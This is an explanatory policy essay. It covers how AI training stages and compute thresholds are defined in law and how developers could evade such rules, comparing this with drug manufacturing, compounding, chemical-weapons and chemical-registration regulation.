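# Defining the regulated stages of building an AI model so that rules cannot be evaded

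## What are the stages of building an AI model, and why do rules have to define them?

Governments have started to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models by attaching legal duties to particular steps in making them. A company whose training run passes a certain size may have to report it, test the model for dangerous abilities or monitor incidents after release. Whether those duties apply depends on how the law defines "training", when it says training begins and whose work it counts towards the size of the run. Regulators of drugs, chemicals and biological research have faced the same problem, because the work they oversee also involves many steps, and people have found ways to do the important part in steps that the rules leave out.

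### One model from start to finish

A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots and coding tools, consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the model does well at some task. Developers seldom publish the whole process. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception. It documents a family of six models along with their data, code and training logs. The largest has about 375 billion parameters and uses about 23.6 billion of them to process each token (a word or a piece of a word).

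Developers start by collecting text, removing duplicates and harmful material, and putting the rest into a form a model can learn from. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence of stages in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts, and note that preparing the data can take a great deal of human labour. The K2 team also used pipelines to produce roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model.

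Pre-training came next and took most of the computation. The team started with an untrained model and trained it to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, adjusting the parameters after each batch. This stage gives a model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. In the next stage, called mid-training, the team continued the same prediction training on another 1.9 trillion tokens, using more carefully chosen data and much longer passages.

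Post-training came next. For the largest model, it began with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checking program scores the result, and the developers adjust the model towards results that score well. The team trained five separate versions this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and a mix of following instructions and declining requests when appropriate. It then merged the five by combining their weights, which took a few minutes. The team tested the merged model, found gaps, and addressed them with fine-tuning, which is further training on selected data, in this case 330 billion tokens of demonstrations.

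For the smallest model in the family, the team replaced that last round with distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. Companies often use distillation to get a small, cheap model that keeps much of a larger one's ability. It can require very little data. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one.

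Evaluation, the testing of a model's abilities, risks and behaviour, has no fixed place in this order. The K2 team tested throughout and used the results to guide later data and training. Once a model is good enough, a company may use it internally, sometimes well before any outsider sees it. Release can mean selling access through a website or programming interface, or publishing the weights for anyone to download and modify. The company then keeps updating the model, often by more fine-tuning. Answering users also takes computation, called inference. Newer "reasoning" models use much more of it because they generate long intermediate steps before answering.

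### Where one stage stops and the next begins

Told in order, the process looks tidier than it is. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, write training as a sequence of phases, each with its own data and its own objective. Within a phase, each step of training has the form

new θ = old θ − η × ∇J(old θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, J measures the model's error on that phase's data, ∇J is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. In pre-training, mid-training and ordinary fine-tuning, J is the same quantity, the error in predicting the next token. Only the data and the settings change. Reinforcement learning changes what J measures, but it too ends in an adjustment of the same parameters.

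The line between pre-training and fine-tuning is a convention. Liu and colleagues note that mid-training "lacks a standard definition", and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports "terminological inconsistency" across the field. Developers also have good technical reasons to move the line. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained small models on 128 billion tokens of general text and introduced computer code in two ways. One group got a blend with 20% code from about a tenth of the way through training. The other switched entirely to code about two-thirds of the way through. The early blend gave better results on code after fine-tuning, and the models forgot less of their general training. These models were tiny, but *K2-Horizon* reports a similar choice at full scale, where the team put into mid-training demonstrations of AI agents at work that it could have saved for post-training.

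Stages also repeat. The K2 team trained its smallest model with two rounds of reinforcement learning on mathematics, alternating with two on coding. When the error spiked during pre-training, the team restarted from an earlier saved copy, so some of the computation went into versions of the model that it discarded. Stages may even merge. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tests a unified training method against six staged ones. If such methods spread, the phrase "the pre-training run" in a law may no longer have a definite meaning.

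### Counting the computation

Because stage names are loose, lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a developer counts as used to train a model. A FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's rating in FLOP per second to the car's speed.

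There are two common ways to work it out. One starts from the model. By the rule of thumb in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and generating text costs about 2. For the largest K2-Horizon model, counting only the parameters active on each token, pre-training comes to

6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

Mid-training adds about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP and the final fine-tuning about 5 × 10^22. The total before reinforcement learning is roughly 2.5 × 10^24, about a quarter of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". If a model of the same size had written the 10 trillion synthetic tokens, that would have taken about 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than mid-training. Merging the five versions changed the model a good deal but added almost no compute.

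The other way starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their speed, and the share of that speed actually achieved (utilisation). *Thomson* (2026), a report on models built by training existing ones further, uses this method to estimate 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model. That is about 2.2 times the figure that a uniform assumption of 30% utilisation would have given, so changing one input can greatly change an honest estimate.

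Developers differ widely in which stages use the most computation, and the two methods don't identify those stages. In *EngGPT2* (2026), pre-training accounts for 5.5 × 10^22 of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. In *Thomson*, continued training on long texts and one stage of reinforcement learning make up 85% of the total. A rule that counted only pre-training from scratch would cover nearly all the computation behind the first model and perhaps none of the developers' own work on the second.

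Legislators use compute as a proxy for a model's dangerous abilities, much as traffic law uses a speed limit as a proxy for dangerous driving. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that a limit of 55 miles per hour is far easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", even though some driving below it is dangerous. Compute does track ability. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, points to the link between training compute and scores on standard tests. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold does not affect small firms and universities.

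The strongest argument for it, to my mind the one that explains its popularity, is timing.

A developer can estimate training compute while drawing up the budget, and an inspector with access to the records can check the figure afterwards. Test results exist only after development, and effects on society only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert working group at the governor's request, calls the point at which a measure can be known its "determination time". It is hard to impose a duty about handling training data on a company that learns it is covered only once its model is on sale.

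Compute can be checked in principle, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that all of them rely on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of verification. Compute is also a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that such nested proxies easily stop serving their purpose. Better algorithms make compute an even less reliable proxy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that the gain for language models is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. The California working group concluded that a compute threshold, if a law uses one at all, works best as an easily applied first filter.

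### What a legal definition has to settle

A rule against "vehicles" in a park plainly covers cars, but people can argue about bicycles and toy cars. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists overcautious compliance by some companies, accidental violations by others, and more litigation as consequences of the same uncertainty in an AI law. To avoid that uncertainty, a definition has to specify who is covered, which activity triggers the duty, and when the duty begins.

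Deciding who a rule covers is difficult because several companies may build one model together, and a downstream developer may modify a model that another organisation built. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats several legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer, expressly to close the loophole that joint development creates. Rules also have to define which activities count. Estimates of training compute have usually included only the final pre-training run, although some laws count more. *Practical Principles* argues that counting so narrowly would let developers "game the system" by leaving out large parts of the work.

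A company needs to know early whether the rules cover it. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider when it reviews the state's definitions, including if a developer can tell before training starts whether it is covered, and if outsiders can verify the answer. These two aims conflict somewhat, because an early answer has to rest on a forecast, and a forecast can leave out training that the developer decides to add later.

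### Five routes round a definition

Evasion here means arranging work to fall outside a rule's wording while still doing what the rule targets, whether or not the arrangement is lawful. There are five main ways to do this.

- Starting the rule late: a shop that pays staff only from the moment its doors open gets half an hour of shelf-stacking for nothing.
- Splitting the work: an office manager who needs three quotes for any order above $10,000 places two orders for $6,000.
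- Relabelling it: a landlord who may not raise the rent introduces a "service charge".
- Moving it to an uncovered stage: a builder waits until the inspector has signed off the house and then knocks through the wall.
- Using an exemption: US workplace-safety rules excuse businesses with at most ten employees from keeping certain injury logs, so an owner might try to stay at ten by taking on everyone else through an agency.

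Each has a counterpart in AI. A developer could leave data generation out of the compute count, split a training run between two companies, call the last part of pre-training "fine-tuning", shift effort from training to inference, or describe a working product as research.

People can evade a rule deliberately, but gaps can also open without anyone intending it, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives examples of both. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then deliberately worked around the agreement by planning missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit. The gap in the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was unintended. The Act imposed royalties on digital recorders because lawmakers expected people to copy music onto digital tape, and it excluded recordings stored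 on computer hard drives. When portable MP3 players arrived, which copied music from hard drives, a court held that the Act did not cover them. The Act was obsolete within six years of passing. The court also noted that any recorder could now escape the Act by passing music through a computer, so people can later exploit a gap that opened unintentionally.

AI law already has a gap that opened without anyone trying to evade the rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong, because early rules relied on it before reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use (inference) grew in importance. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing compute thresholds and finds that every one attaches duties to training and none to inference. Developers made the shift because it improved their models, but a company trying to escape a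 training threshold would make the same shift, and its training logs would look much the same.

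## How do drug rules decide where regulated manufacturing begins and when a changed drug needs new approval?

A chemical company usually makes a drug's active ingredient through a chain of reactions that starts from simple chemicals anyone can buy. Regulators want to control the steps that affect patients, but controlling the whole chain would mean inspecting much of the ordinary chemical industry. Drug rules must therefore define where regulated manufacturing starts, and a company that can choose a late starting point avoids much of the regulation.

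### The first regulated step

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules govern how a factory works. The main international guideline, usually called Q7, comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its edition as *Q7A Good Manufacturing Practice Guidance for Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients* (2001). The guideline calls for a quality unit, independent of production, that releases or rejects every batch of active ingredient. It also calls for staff to record and explain any departure from procedure, and for the company to validate critical steps by showing that they reliably give the intended result.

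Testing the finished ingredient can't replace all this. The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on the Requirements for Selection and Justification of Starting Materials* (2017) gives the example of a vessel that workers cleaned badly after using it for something else. Routine tests would not necessarily detect the residue.

Q7 applies GMP to the manufacture of an active pharmaceutical ingredient (API) only from the point where the "API starting material" enters the process. The starting material can be a raw material, an intermediate (a substance made partway through the process) or another active ingredient, provided it becomes a "significant structural fragment" of the drug. The company chooses the point and documents its reasons. Q7's requirements get stricter from there through final purification and packaging.

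Suppose a company makes a drug in eight steps. Step 1 uses a bulk chemical, each later step works on the product of the one before, and step 8 gives the active ingredient. If the company names the bulk chemical as its starting material, all eight steps fall under GMP. If it names the product of step 6, only steps 7 and 8 do, although the chemistry is the same. The company can then buy the product of step 6 from a contractor that has no independent quality unit and does no validation. An auditing guide from APIC, a European trade body for makers of active ingredients, notes that no written GMP standard exists specifically for making starting materials.

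Read literally, the definition allows this, because the product of step 6 is nearly the whole drug and so is certainly a significant structural fragment. Applicants made that argument often enough that the European Medicines Agency rebutted it in its reflection paper, noting that any intermediate in the chain would pass the same test. The agency also reported that companies were increasingly proposing very short routes from complex, custom-made starting materials, and outsourcing some or all of the manufacturing.

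### How regulators answered

A second ICH guideline, Q11, contains principles for choosing the starting material. Regulators have to see enough of the process to understand how impurities form and how later steps remove them. A step that affects the impurities in the finished drug should normally be inside the regulated part. The starting material should have a defined structure, and the company should normally be able to isolate it. The phrase "significant structural fragment" only distinguishes starting materials from solvents, catalysts and other materials that aid the process. Applicants have to consider all the principles together rather than pick the one that suits them.

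The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q11 on development and manufacture of drug substances* (2017), a set of questions and answers, turns these principles into a procedure. If step 5 in the example creates an impurity that reaches the finished drug at a significant level, step 5 belongs in the regulated process. The company then looks at the steps immediately before it. If step 4 would create a troublesome impurity unless workers kept the temperature within a narrow range, step 4 belongs in the regulated process too. The product of step 3 is then the latest starting material the company can justify, so five steps fall under GMP.

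If the analysis had pointed only to step 7, regulators would still generally expect the company to include one or more earlier steps, because a short regulated route leaves fewer chances to catch contamination or the effects of a supplier changing its method without disclosing it. Q11 sets no minimum number of steps. One of its examples has three steps after the starting material, but the questions and answers caution that three is neither always enough nor mandatory.

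Companies could still try to arrange the process to get a favourable test result, and the regulators anticipated several ways of doing so. In the example, the company might add a purification after step 5 so that the impurity never reached the drug and step 5 no longer seemed to matter. The European Medicines Agency's questions and answers treat a purification added for that reason as inappropriate. The reflection paper does not count recrystallising a late intermediate or turning it into a salt as a chemical step, so a company can't use either to lengthen a short route.

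A company might also claim that its starting material is an ordinary commercial chemical, because applicants generally don't have to justify those. Q11 reserves that category for chemicals normally sold as commodities in an existing market outside the drug industry. Having several suppliers is not enough, since a drug company could arrange this by ordering from several contractors. The test is well designed because it depends on what other industries buy, which the applicant doesn't control. But a genuine commodity can enter as late as the last reaction, leaving only one chemical step under GMP.

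Other companies offered to follow GMP standards voluntarily in the early steps and to accept inspections. The European Medicines Agency rejected these offers in its reflection paper, because inspectors had no legal framework for those sites and nobody could enforce the promise after a change of supplier. The agency was also wary of companies that won approval for a long manufacturing route and later applied to shorten it by renaming an intermediate as the starting material, often while contracting out the removed steps. It considered such changes unlikely to be acceptable without a strong scientific rationale.

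The European Medicines Agency has since marked the reflection paper as no longer valid, but the agency's *Guideline on the chemistry of active substances* (2026), in effect since 1 September 2026, keeps the central expectation that multiple chemical steps should separate the starting material from the drug. It also requires applicants to supply a flow chart of the synthesis before the starting material and the address of every site that makes that material. Adding a site needs approval. The regulator therefore has information about steps that come before GMP applies, which makes a badly placed starting point much easier to notice. AI rules could similarly require developers to describe how they generated their training data, even where the heavier duties begin only with training.

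A trade news report, *API starting materials*, blamed imprecise wording in Q11 for extra questions, additional demands and delayed authorisations. Another, *ICH announces Q&A Document on Q11 Guideline*, complained that standards differed between regions and even within Europe, so a company selling worldwide had to argue the same case several times. The 2017 questions and answers were meant to fix these problems but only partly did so. *Impact of ICH Q11 Questions and Answers* (Tymonko and Burke, 2024) collected the results of 115 starting-material proposals for 38 new drugs from 19 companies. Acceptance rates still differed significantly between regulators, and the European Medicines Agency rejected the highest proportion. Regulators more often rejected materials whose impurities affected the drug, and those with few isolated solids between them and the finished ingredient, roughly as the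 principles would predict. Companies that sought regulators' views during development generally did better. The data come from industry, which wants a single worldwide standard, but the finding that interpretation remains subjective is plausible because the test relies on judgement.

### Changes after approval

The starting point also affects what happens when a company later changes its process. If the company changes a step before the starting material, Q11 leaves it to assess the effect mainly under its own quality system. A change to a step after the starting material alters the approved process, and regulators have formal rules for that.

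In the United States, the rules for changing an approved drug are in section 314.70 of the federal drug regulations, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application). The text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The section sorts changes by their potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency, where these could affect safety or effectiveness.

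| Potential for harm | What the company must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial (major change) | File a supplement and wait for FDA approval before selling the changed product | A new formulation; a change in synthesis that may affect impurities |
| Moderate | File a supplement and wait 30 days; for some changes, start selling once the FDA has received it | Relaxing a test to match an official standard (30 days); adding a test that gives more assurance (immediate) |
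| Minimal (minor change) | Report it in the next annual report | Replacing equipment with the same design |

Some changes fall outside all three categories. Under one common type of application, a company that changes the active ingredient or the route by which patients take the drug has made a different drug and cannot use a supplement to get it approved. It can still use a supplement for a new strength of the same drug.

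The company first decides which category a change falls into. For moderate changes, the FDA has 30 days to decide that the change needed prior approval, in which case the company may not distribute the product. For minor changes, the FDA may learn of a mistake only from the annual report, so a company that wanted to avoid review would have most to gain by calling a change minor. The rule limits that gain by requiring the company to assess every manufacturing change before selling the product and to include the test data in its annual report.

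This approach is hard to evade because the size and name of a change don't determine its category. A tiny adjustment to a late reaction can count as a major change, while a new machine of the same design counts as a minor one. The approach works because an approved drug has written specifications, and chemists can measure whether the changed product still meets them. Regulators who want to apply the same idea to fine-tuned AI models will first have to decide what to measure.

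Drug makers have long complained about the burden of these filings. Congress changed the law on manufacturing changes in 1997, and the FDA's *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004) put the new law into the regulations. According to Pink Sheet, a drug-industry publication, the manufacturers' association PhRMA later pressed the agency to reduce filings for existing products, and the industry argued that lighter rules would encourage companies to manage quality better. Companies can already get some relief by agreeing on tests and acceptance criteria with the FDA in advance. A later change that the agreed protocol covers may then move to a lighter reporting category.

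### Drugs that are still under investigation

A new drug must be tested in people before anyone can know whether it deserves approval, so the law needs an exemption for research. Part 312 of the same regulations, in the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, grants one with limits. The company or researcher running the trial (the sponsor) files an application and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Trials normally grow in phases, with about 20 to 80 people in the first and several hundred to several thousand in the third. The FDA can halt a trial at any point with an order called a clinical hold.

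Other limits stop a sponsor from running a business as research. The sponsor may not promote the drug as safe or effective, distribute it commercially or test market it. A sponsor needs written permission to charge patients and may generally recover only the direct costs of supplying the drug, with an independent accountant approving the calculation. A sponsor also may not "unduly prolong" a trial once the results appear sufficient for a marketing application. Without this limit, a sponsor could extend a trial to keep using the research exemption.

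The ban on promoting a drug before approval applies even to informal conduct. *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast*, a commentary by the law firm AGG, describes an FDA warning letter to a company whose chief executive had suggested in a video interview that an investigational drug had a clinical benefit. The company's website linked to the video. AGG notes that the FDA seldom sends warning letters for promotion before approval, so sponsors may not see the ban as a serious threat.

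### Compounding: an exemption for pharmacists that became an industry

The rules on changes apply to the company that holds an approval, but others may also alter a drug. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) use drug alterations as one comparison for AI models that one organisation builds and another modifies. They warn that modifying a model in this way can make rules on the original developer ineffective. The clearest example of drug alteration is compounding, in which a pharmacist prepares a drug for a patient whom the standard product doesn't suit. A child may need a liquid instead of a tablet, or a patient may be allergic to a dye. US law has long exempted compounding from approval and from GMP, since nobody could run a clinical trial for each preparation.

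The New England Compounding Center, in Framingham, Massachusetts, was licensed as a pharmacy but operated much like a manufacturer. In 2012 it shipped more than 17,000 vials from three contaminated lots of an injectable steroid to clinics in 23 states. Investigators found the laboratory rife with mould and insects (Michigan Public, 2024). A year after the outbreak, the national public health agency, the CDC (2013), counted 751 cases of fungal meningitis and other infections, including 64 deaths, and it later added two cases. Some later accounts give a higher death toll. *Pharmacy exec resentenced to 14 years in meningitis outbreak*, Richer's report for the Associated Press, puts it at 100.

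Federal prosecutors charged the owner, Barry Cadden, and the supervising pharmacist, Glenn Chin, with racketeering, fraud and other crimes. Juries convicted both men but, CBS News reported, acquitted them of second-degree murder. After appeals, a judge increased Cadden's sentence from nine years to 14 and a half, and Chin's from eight to ten and a half. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Boston announced that Chin also had to pay $82 million in restitution. In 2024 Chin pleaded no contest in Michigan to involuntary manslaughter over 11 deaths there.

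The FDA had sent the company a warning letter in 2006, but the agency's authority over compounders was uncertain. In 2002 the Supreme Court had struck down the advertising limits in the federal compounding law of 1997, and appeal courts disagreed about whether the rest of that law survived.

Congress responded with the Drug Quality and Security Act of November 2013, which removed the unconstitutional limits and so settled that the remaining conditions applied nationwide. An ordinary compounding pharmacy keeps its exemption from GMP only if it works from prescriptions for individual patients, though it may prepare limited quantities in advance. The Act also created a category called the "outsourcing facility", which may supply hospitals and clinics in bulk without individual prescriptions but must follow GMP, report harmful effects and accept FDA inspections. The exemption had depended largely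 on the type of business, and the Act tied it more firmly to the activity and its scale. The weak point is that registration is voluntary, so the system relies on inspectors to find pharmacies that do bulk work without registering.

The next dispute was over copying. Compounders generally may not make what is "essentially a copy" of an approved drug, but they have more freedom while the drug is in shortage. Semaglutide and tirzepatide, the ingredients of the weight-loss injections Wegovy and Zepbound, went onto the FDA's shortage list in 2022. Compounders and online clinics built a large trade in cheaper versions when Wegovy's list price was about $1,350 a month. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025, and set deadlines between February and May 2025 for compounders to stop. A compounders' trade association sued over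 both decisions, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block either one.

Sales continued on a different legal basis. For ordinary pharmacies, the law does not treat a product as a copy if the prescriber decides that a change makes a significant difference for an individual patient. Sellers offered unusual doses or added vitamins, and described the result as personalised. The provision was written for cases such as a patient allergic to a dye, but online clinics could use it to prescribe compounded products in very large numbers. Novo Nordisk, which makes Wegovy and had a commercial interest in the matter, estimated in August 2025 that about a million Americans were still using compounded versions.

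In February 2026 the online clinic Hims & Hers announced a compounded semaglutide pill at an introductory price of $49. The FDA said the next day that it would act to restrict the supply of ingredients for mass-marketed copies. Hims & Hers withdrew the pill within days, and Novo Nordisk sued the company over patents.

The shortage exemption had a public trigger and a definite end, and the FDA closed it. By then the sellers had customers, prescribers and suppliers, and they moved to an exemption that depends on a private judgement about each patient, which is much harder for a regulator to check. Restricting this second exemption too tightly would hurt the patients compounding exists to serve, and many buyers of the cheap versions could not afford the approved drugs.

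### "Research use only"

Part 312 lets suppliers ship an unapproved drug for test-tube or animal research without an investigational application if the label carries a prescribed caution ending "Not for use in humans." The supplier must also use due diligence to ensure that the buyer regularly does such research and will use the shipment for it. It must keep records of each recipient, date, quantity and batch for two years and show them to FDA officers on request. The agency can end a supplier's permission if the drug is used for anything other than genuine scientific investigation.

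Online sellers used the label but ignored the other conditions. They offered the public vials of semaglutide, tirzepatide and retatrutide as research chemicals. Retatrutide is a weight-loss drug that Eli Lilly was still testing in trials. In December 2024 the FDA sent warning letters to several of these sellers. It treated the products as unapproved drugs for people despite the labels, because the sellers' websites described the products' effects on the human body. Under US law a product's intended use determines whether it is a drug, and officials can infer that use from how the seller markets it.

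The legal test is sound because a seller that takes orders from anybody with a payment card can't show that it checked whether its customers run laboratories, even if it labels its products "research use only". Enforcement is weaker, because a warning letter carries no penalty by itself and a small seller can cheaply open another website.

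## How do chemical rules stop a controlled product being made in uncontrolled steps?

A drug company needs a regulator's approval, so the regulator can make it justify where the regulated process starts. Most chemical makers never apply for product approval, and many dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses. For example, a substance that can be used as a weapon can also be a step in making a pesticide. International chemical rules have had to define when a substance counts as "produced", including whether it counts if it exists only briefly inside a pipe, and how to treat unlisted chemicals.

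### A ban that depends on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 member states, according to a World Trade Organization (WTO) overview. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the treaty, inspecting military and industrial sites and checking that states destroy their stockpiles.

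Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, published by the OPCW, counts every toxic chemical and precursor as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This rule is called the general-purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A tonne of a toxic chemical at a pesticide works is lawful, but the same tonne is a chemical weapon if an army keeps it for use against people, even if it has not been put into a shell.

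The OPCW text defines a precursor just as broadly, as any reactant used to make a toxic chemical, at any step and by any method. Unlike the drug rules, the Convention does not need to set a starting point, because its purpose test already excludes nearly all ordinary chemistry.

Inspectors can't see intentions, however, so the Convention uses a more physical test for factories, which states must declare and destroy if they were built for weapons. It covers equipment designed, built or used at any time since 1 January 1946 for the "final technological stage" of production, meaning a stage where the material flowing through would contain either of two kinds of chemical. The first is any chemical in Schedule 1, the Convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals. The second is any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in that country.

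Because the test includes the word "designed", it covers plants that never ran. The one-tonne clause extends it to some factories that stop a step short of the finished agent. In a binary weapon, for example, two less dangerous components react to form the agent only inside the munition, so no factory makes the agent, but a plant making a component with no real civilian market still meets the test.

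The Convention excludes plants that could make less than one tonne a year of the agent, the single small facility that each state may run for permitted work, and plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product. It measures capacity by the most a plant can make under ideal conditions, so an owner can't qualify for the one-tonne exclusion by running a plant slowly. The by-product exclusion applies only if the chemical makes up no more than 3% of total output and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection.

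### Chemicals that never leave the pipe

The OPCW relies on three lists of chemicals, called schedules, for routine inspection of industry. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a model United Nations conference, Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 2 falls between them. The more useful a chemical is to industry, the more of it a plant may handle before its owner has to declare it.

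| Schedule | Amount in a year that triggers a declaration |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 100 grams made for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals outside the state's single small facility, with a limit of 10 kg per facility |
| 2 | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne made, processed or consumed, depending on the chemical |
| 3 | More than 30 tonnes made |

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the owner has to check each of the previous three years and the plan for the next one, so a single year below the threshold doesn't remove the duty to declare.

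These amounts depend on what "production" means. Article II defines it as the formation of a chemical through a chemical reaction. "Processing" covers physical work such as purification, and "consumption" means conversion into another chemical. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also requires companies to account for unreacted material as either waste or recycled starting material, so material can't go unrecorded between two steps.

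The definition still left a dispute about what chemists call captive use. Suppose a plant forms 40 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical each year and immediately reacts all of it into something else in the same sealed line. One government could count 40 tonnes because the chemical formed through a reaction, while another could count nothing because none of it left the line. Member states recognised in the OPCW's *Understanding of the Concept of “Captive Use” in Connection with Declarations* (2004) that such cases could lead to "uneven application" of the treaty. They decided that, for declarations, production includes intermediates, by-products and waste that a plant makes and uses up within one manufacturing sequence, provided the chemical is stable enough to isolate, so the 40 tonnes would count if the chemical were that stable.

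The decision depends on whether the chemical could have been isolated, even if the plant never isolates it in normal operation. This is a good test because the plant's owner can change how the line runs but not how stable the chemical is.

In 2005 the member states extended the rule to Schedule 1, even though their scientific advisers knew of no current example. The OPCW's *Understanding Relating to the Concept of “Captive Use” in Connection with Declarations* (2005) also records a worry that the extension might one day restrict legitimate research, because material that nobody isolates would now count towards the small Schedule 1 production limits. The member states therefore asked the OPCW's Executive Council to act promptly on any request to change those limits.

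Regulations also exempt mixtures below a set concentration, because counting every trace of a listed chemical would be unworkable. If that threshold is high, a plant can handle tonnes of the chemical in dilute form without declaring any of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) lowered the US threshold for some Schedule 2 chemicals, so that companies must declare weaker mixtures.

An AI developer that generates synthetic data, trains a model on it and then deletes the data is in much the same position as the plant with the sealed line. If a compute rule counts only what the developer keeps or releases, it leaves out the compute used to generate that data.

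### Weapons that were not on the list

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent. None of the three schedules covered it. Using it as a weapon was still illegal, because the general-purpose criterion covers unlisted chemicals. But the agent fell outside routine verification, so a plant that made it for supposedly peaceful research had none of the declaration duties that apply to Schedule 1 chemicals, and inspectors had no regular reason to look for it.

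Member states agreed to two sets of additions to Schedule 1 in November 2019, one proposed by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other by Russia. These were the first changes to the schedules since governments negotiated the treaty. Some of the new entries cover families of related chemicals instead of single ones. The additions took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) added them to its regulations the following January, in a rule that also clarified what "production" means for declarations.

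Part of the delay was procedural, but governments also have a reason to hesitate before listing an obscure agent, because anyone who reads a public list of weapons learns that the chemicals on it work. Public lists will therefore tend to be least complete for the newest dangers.

The purpose test also had a gap in its exception for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in an incapacitating gas, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether the exception allowed this. In 2021 the member states decided that the exception does not cover spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The Trench's conference report *OPCW* quotes South Korea's delegate as saying that "the decision does not create any obligations for States Parties". On that view, the decision records a shared understanding that states can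 cite in an argument, but it does not change the treaty's text.

### Substitutes for listed drug precursors

Illegal drug laboratories have made far more effort to evade chemical control lists than weapons programmes have, because they have a strong profit motive and can change suppliers quickly. A 1988 United Nations treaty lists precursor chemicals whose trade governments must monitor. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* compares AI with chemicals because controls on chemical suppliers are meant to prevent misuse by their customers.

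A US law of 1988 regulated bulk sales of ingredients used to make methamphetamine but exempted finished medicines that contained them, so traffickers bought cold and allergy tablets in bulk. Congress narrowed the exemption several times, and in 2006 it moved the remaining products behind pharmacy counters and limited how much each customer could buy. These restrictions also made the medicines less convenient to buy for people with colds.

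As controls on listed precursors tightened, suppliers began to offer close chemical relatives that were not on any list. Officials call these "designer precursors". They have little or no lawful use, and laboratories buy them only to turn them into the controlled substance or something equivalent. Adding a chemical to the UN lists requires an assessment and an international vote, and a supplier can switch to another relative much sooner.

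Regulators responded by listing whole families of chemicals. In 2024 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs put two series of closely related precursors under control in a single decision, to cover relatives before traffickers adopted them. A family listing is harder to evade, but it is still defined by chemical structure, so a supplier can look for a chemical just outside it or switch to an unrelated starting material. It can also cover chemicals that nobody misuses and that legitimate researchers need. Family listing works best where the whole family has few lawful uses, which is generally true of designer precursors.

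### When an intermediate is only an intermediate

European chemical law has almost the opposite aim. The 2006 REACH regulation requires companies to register the chemicals they make or import and supply safety data about them. Companies may also need authorisation for each use of the most worrying substances. Intermediates, which companies make to turn into something else, are regulated more lightly because people are less likely to come into contact with them. REACH divides intermediates into three categories.

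| Type of intermediate | Registration | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-isolated: stays inside the equipment where the reactions take place, apart from samples | None; REACH does not apply | Not needed |
| On-site isolated: leaves the equipment and is used up on the same site | From 1 tonne a year, using information the company already has | Exempt |
| Transported isolated: goes to another site | As for on-site, with the user's containment also confirmed, and some test data above 1,000 tonnes a year | Exempt |

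A company can use the lighter registration for isolated intermediates only under "strictly controlled conditions", which means that equipment contains the substance throughout its lifecycle. Otherwise the company has to register the substance in full.

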